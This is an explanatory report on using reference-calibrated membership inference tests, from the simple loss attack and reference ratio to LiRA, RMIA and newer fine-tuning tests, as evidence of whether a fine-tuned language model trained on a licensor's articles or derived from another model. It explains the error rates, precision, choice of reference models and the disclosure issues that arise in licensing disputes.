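# Reference-calibrated membership inference as evidence of provenance for fine-tuned language models in licensing disputes

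## What must be proved when a fine-tuned model is said to breach a licence?

Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for whether a machine-learning model was trained on a particular text. Computer scientists devised the tests to measure privacy leaks. In the reference-calibrated kind, the tester compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to the text with the probability from a reference model believed not to have trained on it. Rights-holders are interested in these tests because a breach of licence can depend on training data that only the other party can see.

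Suppose that a publisher of legal news sells access to its articles on terms that forbid training AI on them. A software company builds a chatbot for legal questions by taking a language model that another developer released for anyone to download and training it further on legal material. The publisher suspects that this material included 1,000 of its articles. Its accusation is a text-use claim, meaning a claim that someone trained or fine-tuned a model on a particular rights-holder's text. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a 2025 report on AI training, cites a real model built this way, SaulLM-7B, whose developers continued training an existing model on legal text.

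A derivation claim is about where the model itself came from. For example, a developer might release a model under a licence that bars commercial use, then suspect that a rival's paid product is a fine-tune of it. Building on other people's models is common and often permitted. Perplexity and Nvidia trained Meta's Llama 3 models further to make Sonar and Nemotron, respectively. But Meta requires people to accept a licence agreement before they download its models, so a dispute over terms is easy to imagine.

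Researchers have had to decide what counts as derivation. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), the question is whether one model comes from another by "lighter customization such as fine-tuning". *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also counts quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Under the definition in *Stemma* (2026), two models with similar architecture, training and performance are unrelated unless they are the same model underneath or one descends from the other.

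Proving one claim does not prove the other. The chatbot company may have had the right to use the base model but not the articles, and the developer's rival may have taken the weights without using the developer's text.

Proving either claim is not enough to establish a breach. The publisher must also show that the chatbot company did the training and that no licence covered it. It can be hard to show who did the training because articles circulate on the web, and the base model's developer may have collected the same 1,000 articles years earlier. The chatbot would then carry traces of text that the company never used. The Copyright Office warns that speaking broadly of a model's "training" can obscure which data was used, for what purpose, and by whom.

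### Tokens, probabilities and the stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the start of a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). After "The judge dismissed the", a good model assigns a high probability to "case" and a very low one to "window". A tester can run a whole article through the model and record the probability it assigns to each token in the article.

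The product of several hundred such probabilities is absurdly small, so testers take logarithms and average them. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, write the mean log-probability of a text x with L tokens as

LL(x) = (1/L) × Σ log f(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to L,

where f is the model's probability for token x_t given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have natural logarithms of −0.69, −2.30 and −3.91, and a mean of −2.30. The closer the mean is to zero, the more predictable the model finds the text.

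During training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts the weights so that each actual token becomes slightly more probable in its context. The model should therefore assign a higher probability to an article it was trained on than it would have otherwise. But any competent model assigns a high probability to an article full of stock legal phrases, so a tester wants a reference for comparison.

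Developers usually train language models in stages. They first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of general text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, pretrained OLMo 2 1B, a small model it has published along with its data, on 4 trillion tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering legal questions. In full fine-tuning, they adjust all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computation. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as freezing the base model and training only a few small matrices added to it.

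Post-training covers the techniques that developers apply to a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to it. The official post-training recipe for OLMo 2 1B begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It ends with two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

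These labels are imprecise. A company can do "continued pre-training" on a model that someone else finished long ago, as was done for SaulLM-7B. The name the chatbot company gives to the stage at which it trained on the articles hardly matters to the publisher, but the amount of other training that came afterwards may matter a good deal.

### Open weights and closed interfaces

Anyone with suitable hardware can compute the probability a model assigns to any text if its developer releases the weights. If the developer offers only an interface, the publisher gets only what the interface returns, which is often generated text without probabilities.

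*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists which token probabilities the main commercial interfaces return. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return none. Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models returns them for the five most likely tokens, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return them for twenty. Newer models may return fewer. A post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although 2.5 Flash did. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support them. These are users' reports, and companies change such settings without much notice.

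Even probabilities for the twenty most likely words at each position may not be enough. The tester needs the probability of the word the journalist chose, and a distinctive word may rank 300th. The interface then omits the probability exactly where the article departs from boilerplate.

The legal chatbot is probably even harder to test. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) assume that specialised chatbots normally allow only prompt-and-response access, and note that their makers typically do not disclose the fine-tuning data. Niu and colleagues work around the missing probabilities by giving the model the same opening many times and counting how often the expected word, or one close in meaning, comes next. They tested short excerpts, drawing 100 samples per word on open models but only 10 on commercial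 ones to save money. At 100 samples per word, an 800-word article needs 80,000 requests, and the publisher's 1,000 articles would need 80 million if all were of that length.

A company that hosts its own chatbot could produce the figures if a court ordered it to, though. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists common software for running models, including Hugging Face's and Nvidia's, that can return token probabilities when the operator configures it to.

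### Why borrow a test from privacy auditing?

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the problem in the form researchers still use: given a record and the ability to query a model, decide whether the record was in the training set. They were worried about patients, because if a hospital trains a model on people with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals the diagnosis. They tested classifiers, which sort records into categories, and reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% on models trained on 10,000 shopping records with Google's and Amazon's commercial services respectively. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, say the idea has roots in earlier "tracing" attacks on medical datasets. They call membership inference by far the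 most common way to audit a trained model for privacy, largely because it requires no change to the training process.

Membership inference is attractive to the publisher because the publisher has the articles and access to the chatbot, so it needs nobody's cooperation. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) use the term "training data proof" for evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a model was trained on particular data. They doubt that ordinary membership inference can supply it.

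A privacy auditor who works for the developer has the training set and can check every guess against it. The auditor is also playing the attacker, and a few wrong guesses do little harm. In court, the publisher cannot check its guesses, and whenever it guesses wrong it falsely accuses somebody.

### Error rates, and what a positive result is worth

Statisticians treat the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which the claimant has to discredit, is that the company trained the chatbot without this article. Zhang and colleagues make this precise by imagining that the company collected the article and then tossed a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. Under the null hypothesis, it deleted the article.

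The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If nine of 999 comparable articles that the company cannot have used score at least as high as the disputed article, its p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. Misreading this as a 1% chance that the company is innocent could do real damage in court.

The tester sets a threshold and labels every text that scores above it a member of the training data. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the test wrongly labels as members, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it correctly identifies. Lowering the threshold raises both. Zhang and colleagues define the FPR more strictly, as the chance of a false alarm on one fixed text over repeated trainings of the model without that text. Whether anyone can measure this for a commercial model is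 disputed.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with 0.5 equal to guessing. AUC is a poor guide for a claimant because it can hide how reliable a test's most confident answers are. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest, which gives an AUC barely above 0.5. They also ran a simple test that classified 60% of an evenly split set of images correctly, but was right about only 48% of the images in the 1% it rated likeliest to be members. A claimant needs to know the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, commonly 1% or less.

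Then comes the number that a judge would presumably want, precision: of the texts that the test flags, how many were really in the training data? It depends on how common members were among the candidates to begin with. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, give the formula, with p for the share of members:

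precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic rates for this calculation. The researchers re-ran a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with chosen documents inserted, and used the official run, which lacked those documents, as the reference. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught 3.8% of documents that the model had trained on once. If those rates held for the publisher's 1,000 articles, the test would flag about 10 articles if the model had trained on none of them, and about 38 if it had trained on each of them once.

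| Articles the company really used | Correct flags, on average | False flags, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| 50 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8% |

The test is the same in every row. If none of the articles had been used, the publisher would still find about ten "hits", and a lawyer who presented only those ten would have an impressive-looking exhibit that was no evidence of use. Fine-tuning often passes over a small dataset several times, so the test may detect more of the training articles in a real chatbot than it did here after one exposure, but it would still produce false hits.

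In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues objected that researchers typically assume an even split of members and non-members. Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member. That requires an FPR below 1%, because at 1% even a test that catches every member reaches only 92% precision. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examined one of the strongest known tests at member shares of 10% and below, and its precision was often well below what a confident accusation would need.

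In a lawsuit, nobody knows the share of members. That share represents how plausible the accusation was before anyone ran the test, so an email about scraping the publisher's site would change how likely membership is, given the same score.

The publisher can try to show either that a particular article was in the data (a document-level claim) or that its 1,000 articles as a body were (a collection-level claim). The collection-level claim is much easier to prove because it pools weak evidence across articles, provided the comparison texts are well matched.

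### Who holds what

Ertan and colleagues model the dispute as a game between a prosecutor, who has a text and can query the model, an accused, who has the training data, and a judge, who never sees that data. They argue that training corpora may stay out of reach even in litigation because of trade secrets, privacy law or contracts. This seems more plausible for a trillion-token pretraining corpus than for the files one company used to fine-tune a legal chatbot, which might fit on a memory stick. The table shows the likely position in the publisher's case. Its last column lists what a court order could reach, though a court might grant less.

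| Item | Publisher at the start | Chatbot company | What a disclosure order could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The articles | All of them, with drafts and dates | Copies, if the claim is true | The company's copies and their source |
| Base model | A download, if the weights are open and the company has named it | The exact version | Confirmation of the version |
| Chatbot | Text answers, perhaps some probabilities | The weights | The weights, or probabilities for any chosen text |
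| Fine-tuning data | Nothing | The files, unless deleted | The files, open to a plain text search |
| Training recipe | Marketing material at best | Settings, data order, number of passes | Enough to retrain without the articles |
| Logs | Its own web server's record of visitors | Download and training records | Dates, file names, saved intermediate versions |

If the company hands over complete fine-tuning files, the publisher can search them for its articles and has little use for a statistical test. Membership inference is more useful earlier, when the publisher is trying to justify its request for the files, or later, if they are missing or the publisher has reason to think them incomplete. The training recipe is also valuable, because an expert could use it to build the counterfactual model, the same chatbot trained without the disputed articles, which is the best possible reference.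 This might cost very little if it only means repeating a LoRA fine-tune, but retraining a large model from scratch would be prohibitively expensive.

In a derivation dispute the claimant starts from a stronger position. As the developer, it has full access to its own model, including the weights and every probability the model produces. *Stemma* and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* both assume this access. The developer cannot see inside the rival's model, and may be able to query it only through an interface that returns text. An order to produce the rival's weights would let an expert compare them directly with the developer's.

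## How does a reference-calibrated membership test work?

Every version of the test starts with LL(x), the mean log-probability per token that the suspect model assigns to the disputed text. The versions differ in what the tester compares this number with. The one that needs the least computation uses a fixed cut-off. The one that needs the most requires the tester to train hundreds of extra models to find out what number to expect.

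### The loss attack

A model's loss on a text x is its negative log-likelihood, −LL(x), and training on the text lowers it. The loss attack therefore classifies x as a member of the training data if LL(x) exceeds a chosen threshold τ. The tester runs the text through the suspect model only once.

A single threshold on the average log-probability per token works badly because texts differ so much in how predictable they are. Suppose the legal publisher's archive contains a notice of a court's holiday hours and an interview with a retired judge whose phrasing is hard to predict. The notice uses standard wording, so any competent model gives it about −0.9 per token whether or not it trained on it. The interview gets −3.2 from a model that never trained on it and −2.9 from one that did. Any threshold low enough to catch the interview also flags the notice, even for a model that never trained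 on it.

When Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on an image classifier at a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified none of the members. But the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members. High loss on an article could therefore help the chatbot company more than low loss would help the publisher. This result may not carry over to language models, though, because the classifier fitted its training images almost perfectly, while a language model trained on an article once fits it much more loosely.

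The same weakness appears in text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for memorised ones among those with the lowest perplexity, exp(−LL(x)). Much of what this found was the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated. With the simplest sampling method, only 9% of the passages inspected were memorised.

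### Subtracting the difficulty

The remedy is to find out how predictable the text is to a model that never trained on it. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, define a calibrated score for any membership score s:

s_cal(x) = s(suspect, x) − average of s(g, x) over reference models g,

where the reference models come from the same kind of training data as the suspect model. They call this difficulty calibration. If a non-member is easy, the reference models also give it a high score, and the subtraction removes most of it. In most of their experiments they trained only one reference model, and the most accurate threshold was often barely above zero.

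With LL(x) as the score and a single reference model, this becomes the reference ratio:

r(x) = LL_suspect(x) − LL_reference(x).

The difference in log-probability is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities. If the suspect model trained on both of the publisher's documents, the holiday notice has a ratio near 0 and the interview has a ratio of 0.3. Since exp(0.3) is about 1.35, the suspect model assigns the interview's tokens probabilities that are, on geometric average, about 35% higher than the reference model's.

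Several research groups have used slightly different forms of this idea. *Extracting Training Data* compared the largest GPT-2, with 1,558 million weights, with versions of 117 and 345 million, on the theory that smaller models memorise less. It also tried zlib, a file-compression program, as a reference, since any measure of how predictable a text is will do. Ranking with the two smaller models as references uncovered 13 and 10 random-looking strings, such as identifiers, while ranking with zlib uncovered one and mostly found common text. *Extracting Training Data* divided one log-perplexity by the other. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) instead divides the perplexities themselves, and the logarithm of that quotient is −r(x). Anyone comparing figures from two expert reports should first check the sign and form of the score.

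*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the subtraction can matter. The suspect models had trained on 1.2 million hospital notes, while the main reference model had trained on medical abstracts but not on those notes. Because masked models fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, the researchers hid 15% of the tokens at a time and combined the results into a score for the whole text. On one suspect model, comparison with the reference raised the AUC from 0.66 for plain loss to 0.90.

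Testers set the threshold by computing the ratio for many texts known to be non-members and taking the percentile that matches the false-positive rate they will accept.

Calibration can hide training on predictable text. A mean log-probability cannot rise above zero, so if a reference model already gives a court form −0.2, training on that form can raise its score by at most 0.2, however often the company repeats it. An odd, difficult text that the company never used can gain that much by chance. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes this overlap between easy members (predictable texts used in training) and hard non-members (difficult texts that were not), and recommends using the raw score as well as the calibrated one. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that calibration considerably raises the scores of some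 non-members that had medium or large losses. The test is therefore unlikely to produce strong evidence from the publisher's most formulaic articles, and a ratio near zero on one of them does not show that the company left it out of training.

### Why a ratio, and why many models

A single reference model isn't enough to judge whether the gap between two models' scores is large. Whether a reference ratio of 0.25 is large for an article, for example, depends on how much the article's score would vary among models that never trained on it. Those models differ in their other training data, the order in which they process it and the random numbers used in training.

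Carlini and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test between two populations of models. Q_in(x) contains the models that training would produce if the data included x, and Q_out(x) contains those it would produce without x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, tells the tester which test catches the most members at a given false-positive rate: the one that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio

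Λ = p(suspect model | Q_in(x)) / p(suspect model | Q_out(x)).

Suppose the tester allows a 1% false-positive rate. Treating an observation as proof of membership raises the false-positive rate in proportion to how probable the observation is for a non-member, and raises the share of members caught in proportion to how probable it is for a member. The likelihood ratio is the probability for a member divided by the probability for a non-member. The tester therefore catches the most members by accepting the observations with the highest likelihood ratios until the false-positive rate reaches 1%.

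Nobody can compute the probability of a particular set of billions of weights, so Carlini and colleagues replace the whole model with one number, its score on x, and assume that this number follows a bell curve (Gaussian) in each population. The lemma's guarantee applies only to the extent that these simplifications hold.

Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has an online and an offline form. The online form goes like this:

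1. Draw random training sets from the same kind of data that the suspect model trained on. Train half of the new models with x added (the "in" models) and half without it (the "out" models).
2. Record the score of x on every one of them.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation for the in models, μ_in and σ_in, and for the out models, μ_out and σ_out.
4. Score x on the suspect model, call the result s, and compute

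Λ = g(s; μ_in, σ_in) / g(s; μ_out, σ_out),

where g(s; μ, σ) = exp(−(s − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) is the height of the bell curve at s.

For a classifier, the score is log(p/(1 − p)) rather than p, the probability of the correct label, because probabilities near 0 or 1 do not form a bell curve. For text, the simplest score is LL(x) itself.

The offline form drops the in models. It asks only how unusual the suspect model's score would be for a non-member:

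z = (s − μ_out) / σ_out, p = 1 − Φ(z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. A small p points to membership. The tester can train all the out models before knowing which texts to test, so a new accusation costs no new training. Carlini and colleagues found that this gives up little. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the offline form caught at most 20% fewer members than the online form with the same number of models.

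Their image experiments also show how much each step contributes. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, subtracting the out mean raised the share of members caught from 0% to 1.3%. Rescaling the probabilities raised it to 4.7%, and scoring shifted and mirrored copies of each image raised it to 7.1%. Fitting the bell curve did not improve the offline form, but it roughly tripled the success of the online form.

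The obvious objection is the cost of training the reference models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models for most datasets, though they saw diminishing benefits beyond 64. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used 128 reference models per experiment. But the same models can be used to test many texts. If the publisher's expert fine-tuned 64 copies of the base model, each on a random half of the 1,000 articles mixed with other legal text, about 32 copies would have trained on any given article and the rest would not. Using LoRA might make this affordable.

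Getting the reference models right is harder. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) state the usual assumption that the tester knows the distribution of the training data, the model's architecture and the training algorithm. Of these, the publisher might know only the architecture before disclosure.

### Three documents with the same reference ratio

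The figures in this example are invented. One of the publisher's articles scores −2.10 nats per token on the chatbot (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). The expert's out models average −2.35 on the same article, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the in models average −2.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

In the offline test, z is (−2.10 + 2.35)/0.08, or about 3.1, and p is about 0.001. If the company did not use the article, a score this high would turn up roughly once in a thousand trainings. In the online test, the bell curves for the in and out models have heights of 3.52 and 0.038 at −2.10, so the likelihood ratio is about 93. The observed score is therefore about 93 times as likely if the company used the article as if it did not. This does not mean the odds are 93 to 1 that the company used it.

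The table adds the holiday notice and the judge's interview, also with invented figures. All three documents have a reference ratio of 0.25 if the reference is the average of the out models.

| Document | Score on the chatbot | Out models: mean (SD) | In models: mean (SD) | Offline p | Online likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | −2.10 | −2.35 (0.08) | −2.05 (0.10) | 0.001 | 93 |
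| Holiday notice | −0.65 | −0.90 (0.08) | −0.85 (0.08) | 0.001 | 6 |
| Interview | −2.95 | −3.20 (0.25) | −2.90 (0.25) | 0.16 | 1.6 |

The notice has the same tiny p-value as the article, but its likelihood ratio is only 6. Training on the notice itself would hardly explain its high score, since that raises the average by only 0.05. Dozens of near-identical notices in the fine-tuning data may have pushed the score up instead. The offline test cannot detect this because it never measures how a member would score. The interview's score, by contrast, varies so much from one training run to the next that a rise of 0.25 is unremarkable.

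The gap between the in and out means is 0.30 for both the article and the interview. *AI Safety* (Savine, 2024), a thesis on fine-tuned models, gives the established name for such a gap, counterfactual memorisation, which is the average performance on a text when it is in the training data minus the average when it is not. Two texts can have the same gap even though one, here the interview, is far harder to identify from a single model.

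The p-value of 0.001 is also somewhat suspect. If the expert trained 32 out models and counted how many scored as high as the chatbot, the count would be zero, which shows little more than that such scores are rarer than about 1 in 32. Getting from there to 1 in 1,000 relies on the assumed shape of the bell curve.

What if the expert has only one reference model? One number has no spread, so the expert cannot estimate σ_out for the article and has to use the same borrowed σ for every text. Then μ_out is just the reference model's score, and

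z = (LL_suspect(x) − LL_reference(x)) / σ = r(x) / σ.

Offline LiRA with one reference model and a shared variance divides every reference ratio by the same constant, so it ranks texts exactly as the reference ratio does and catches the same members at any false-positive rate. An expert who reports this test as LiRA is therefore still using the reference ratio to detect members. Only the p-values change, and their accuracy depends on the borrowed σ.

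A shared variance is still often the sensible choice. Carlini and colleagues found that it beat separate variances when they had fewer than 64 models, because a standard deviation estimated from a few values is unreliable. However, a shared variance makes the article and the interview in the table indistinguishable.

### Ranking against other texts

A claimant with one or two reference models can get a scale from other texts instead. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, call their version RMIA, for robust membership inference attack. It compares the disputed text x with many comparison texts y drawn at random from the same population. Its score is the share of these for which

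[P(x | suspect) / P(x)] / [P(y | suspect) / P(y)] ≥ γ,

where P(x) is the average probability of x across the reference models and γ is a number of at least 1. In other words, the disputed text must gain more from the suspect model than the comparison text does. With one reference model and per-token averages, the condition is just r(x) − r(y) ≥ log γ.

In the earlier example, nine of 999 comparable articles score at least as high as the disputed one. With γ at 1, the RMIA score is 990/999, or 0.991. This corresponds to the p-value of 0.01, and the publisher can calculate it without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. However, the comparison articles must resemble the disputed one in everything except possible use in training, which is hard to achieve.

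Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that their test, RMIA, had an AUC at least 25% higher than LiRA's on one set of images with a single reference model. They argue that RMIA outperforms LiRA with any number of reference models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* disputes this, citing evidence that no newer method outperforms LiRA once the tester has more than 128 shadow models (the extra models LiRA requires). This objection doesn't apply to a publisher with one reference model, who can use RMIA, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues developed it on images and shopping records.

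### Which reference model?

For a fine-tuned model, the tester can choose among several references, and each also requires the chatbot's own probabilities for every token of the article.

| Reference | What the publisher needs |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's base model | The exact version, and its weights or token probabilities |
| An unrelated model | Any model that gives token probabilities and did not train on the articles |
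| The base model, fine-tuned by the publisher on similar text | Base weights or a fine-tuning service for that model, legal text without the articles, and a guess at the company's recipe |
| The base model, fine-tuned on the chatbot's output | The same access to the base model, and about 1,000 answers from the chatbot |
| The chatbot, trained further on other text | The chatbot's weights |

The base model is the natural first choice of reference. It requires no additional training, and if its developer had already trained it on the articles, that training would affect both models' scores, so comparing them cancels most of the effect and leaves mainly the effect of fine-tuning.

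But fine-tuning on legal material makes all legal text more probable, whether or not it was in the data. The rise for text outside the data is called domain spillover, and Banaei and colleagues observed such shifts in documents that they had never inserted into training. In the invented example, suppose the base model gives the article −2.55, so the reference ratio is 0.45. The out models reach −2.35 without training on the article, so any similar article would have gained 0.20. The remaining 0.25 is specific to this article, and a publisher that reported 0.45 without testing comparison articles would be overstating its case.

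An unrelated model is the easiest reference to obtain and probably the worst. If it is weaker at legal English, every legal article will have a high ratio. If it also trained on the publisher's articles, which is likely for articles on the open web, the ratio shrinks and the test misses real use. Models also split text into tokens differently. If one model splits an article into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500, their mean log-probabilities per token are not comparable. The tester should compare the total log-probability of the same text, or divide both totals by its number of characters.

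If the publisher fine-tunes its own copy of the base model on legal text that excludes its articles, it can imitate the spillover and subtract that too. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared such a reference with the plain base model across four language models and three datasets, and the fine-tuned reference gave a higher AUC in all twelve combinations. But the quality of the reference depends heavily on the text used to fine-tune it. Performance fell when they replaced text from the same source as the training data with text from the same general field, and fell again when they used irrelevant text.

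Data from the company would solve most of this, because an expert could then build the counterfactual model. Losing the random seed does not seem to matter much. When Banaei and colleagues used a reference from a run with a different seed, it kept 92% of the exact counterfactual's advantage over guessing, as measured by AUC.

If the company doesn't disclose its data, the publisher could try to approximate it using the chatbot's output. In their SPV-MIA method, Fu and colleagues prompt the suspect model with short fragments of text and fine-tune the base model on what it generates. The resulting reference resembles the suspect model in subject and style but has presumably memorised little of any particular article. In their tests, it did almost as well as a reference fine-tuned on data from the same source as the training set. About 1,000 queries were enough, and using unrelated prompts reduced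 performance by 3.6% at most.

SPV-MIA also uses a different signal, measuring whether a text's probability stands out from those of slightly reworded versions, so its large lead over the other methods is not due to the reference alone. Training a reference on the chatbot's output carries two risks for the publisher. If the chatbot recites one of the articles, the reference will train on it and the test will be more likely to miss it. The chatbot's terms may also forbid training other models on its output, and breaking them would embarrass the claimant in a licensing case.

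A claimant who has the chatbot's weights can make a reference model from the chatbot itself. Watson and colleagues trained the suspect model further on other data from the same distribution, because neural networks tend to forget earlier examples. An example's score before this extra training minus its score afterward shows how much the model forgot. On one image dataset, this method had an AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.676 for plain loss and 0.731 for references trained from scratch.

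A second model may not even be necessary. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) keeps the formulas of offline LiRA but replaces other models' scores on x with the suspect model's scores on similar non-members. These neighbours have to be close enough to x to be equally difficult, yet far enough away that training on x has not raised their scores too. Rita and colleagues tested this on images. The method would be awkward to use on news articles, because the closest neighbour of a story is often another outlet's version of it, which the company may also have trained on.

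## How often does the test catch text used in fine-tuning?

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best current tests catch about 13% to 38% of the texts used in a typical laboratory fine-tune. The plain reference ratio, which uses the base model as the reference, catches about 5%. If the chatbot company had trained on all 1,000 of the publisher's articles under those conditions, the reference ratio would flag about 50 of them and the better tests 130 to 380. Each test would flag about 10 if the company had used none. Detection rates in single experiments range from 0% to 99%, though, and much of that variation comes from choices the publisher cannot see, such as how many times the company trained on the same data.

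### Better ways to read the same probabilities

Three of the newer tests need only the suspect model and its base model. They all start from the change that fine-tuning made to each token's log-probability,

δ_t = log p_suspect(x_t) − log p_base(x_t),

where each probability depends on the tokens before x_t. The reference ratio is the mean of δ_t over the article. Chen, Du and colleagues, in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, looked at what this averaging loses. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, for three epochs (complete passes over the data) on 10,000 texts from the Khan Academy part of Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. They held back another 10,000 for comparison. The mean of δ_t was 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, so domain spillover accounted for about five sixths of the members'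 gain. Some tokens, mostly the subject's own vocabulary, also had enormous gains in members and non-members alike, and one such token can swamp everything else in an article's average.

Their remedy is a vote. Window-based comparison, or WBC, slides a window of w tokens along the article and counts how often the suspect model beats the base model:

T(w) = (number of windows in which the δ_t add up to more than 0) / (n − w + 1),

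where n is the number of tokens in the article. The final score averages T(w) over ten window sizes from 2 to 40. Suppose that nine windows gain 0.1 each and a tenth loses 3. The average is −0.21, which points away from membership, but the vote is nine to one in favour. On the Khan Academy texts, WBC caught 14.6% of members at a 1% FPR, and only 5.1% when the researchers took away the voting. A share above one half proves nothing by itself, because spillover lifts non-members too.

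Across eleven collections, including news, product reviews and Reddit posts, WBC caught 13% of members on average, ranging from 2.8% to 19.8%. The paper's introduction gives the average as 14.6%, but that figure matches only the Khan Academy result. At a 0.1% FPR, WBC caught about 2%.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, discard more of the article. Their test, EZ-MIA, uses only error positions, meaning the tokens where the suspect model's top guess is wrong. The reason is in the arithmetic of training. One training step pushes up the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. A token with a p of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, and a token with a p of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95. An article's surprising words should therefore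 carry most of the trace of training, even if the model still guesses them wrong afterwards. The test computes

EZ = (sum of the positive δ_t) / (sum of the sizes of the negative δ_t)

over the error positions, and a high value points to membership. In one experiment on Wikipedia text, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 69% of error positions in members and 52% in non-members. At the other positions the figures were 32% and 28%.

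EZ-MIA caught 37% of members on average at a 1% false positive rate, and 10% at 0.1%. In a smaller trial, counting the share of error positions where the probability rose did slightly better than the EZ formula (AUC of 0.904 against 0.895). This fits Chen and colleagues' finding about voting, and the result is more believable because two groups reached it in different ways.

The inventors of WBC and EZ-MIA chose by hand which signals of membership to use. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), researchers at the software company JetBrains, trained a classifier to find the signal instead. Labelled examples are easy to make, because anyone who fine-tunes a model knows exactly which texts are members. The researchers fine-tuned ten models on three collections of text and computed 154 numbers for each token, such as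 its loss and its rank in the predictions of both the fine-tuned model and the reference model. They then trained a small neural network, LT-MIA, to separate members from non-members using these numbers. On models and datasets not used in its training, LT-MIA caught 38% of members at a 1% FPR and 17% at 0.1%. EZ-MIA caught 23% and 6% on the same models.

LT-MIA learned only from transformers, the standard design for language models, but it still caught 40% to 59% of members in three models with quite different designs. This is useful if the chatbot has an unusual architecture. However, LT-MIA is a network with almost 500,000 weights, so its results can't be explained to a judge in a paragraph, as WBC's vote can.

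### Better references

These tests were designed to outperform SPV-MIA, an earlier test that builds its reference from the suspect model's own output. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA for ten epochs. In their experiments, SPV-MIA caught 47% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and the plain reference ratio caught 10%.

*DF-MIA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the reference model on the texts being tested. A reference trained on a non-member will predict it well, so the suspect model will no longer seem to have an advantage on it. Training on members would hide the suspect model's advantage on those too. The tester therefore first runs a rough test to guess which texts are non-members, gives those more weight by copying them into the reference's training set more often, and changes a few words in the half with the highest weights. DF-MIA caught 13% of members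 on average, compared with 4% for the plain reference ratio.

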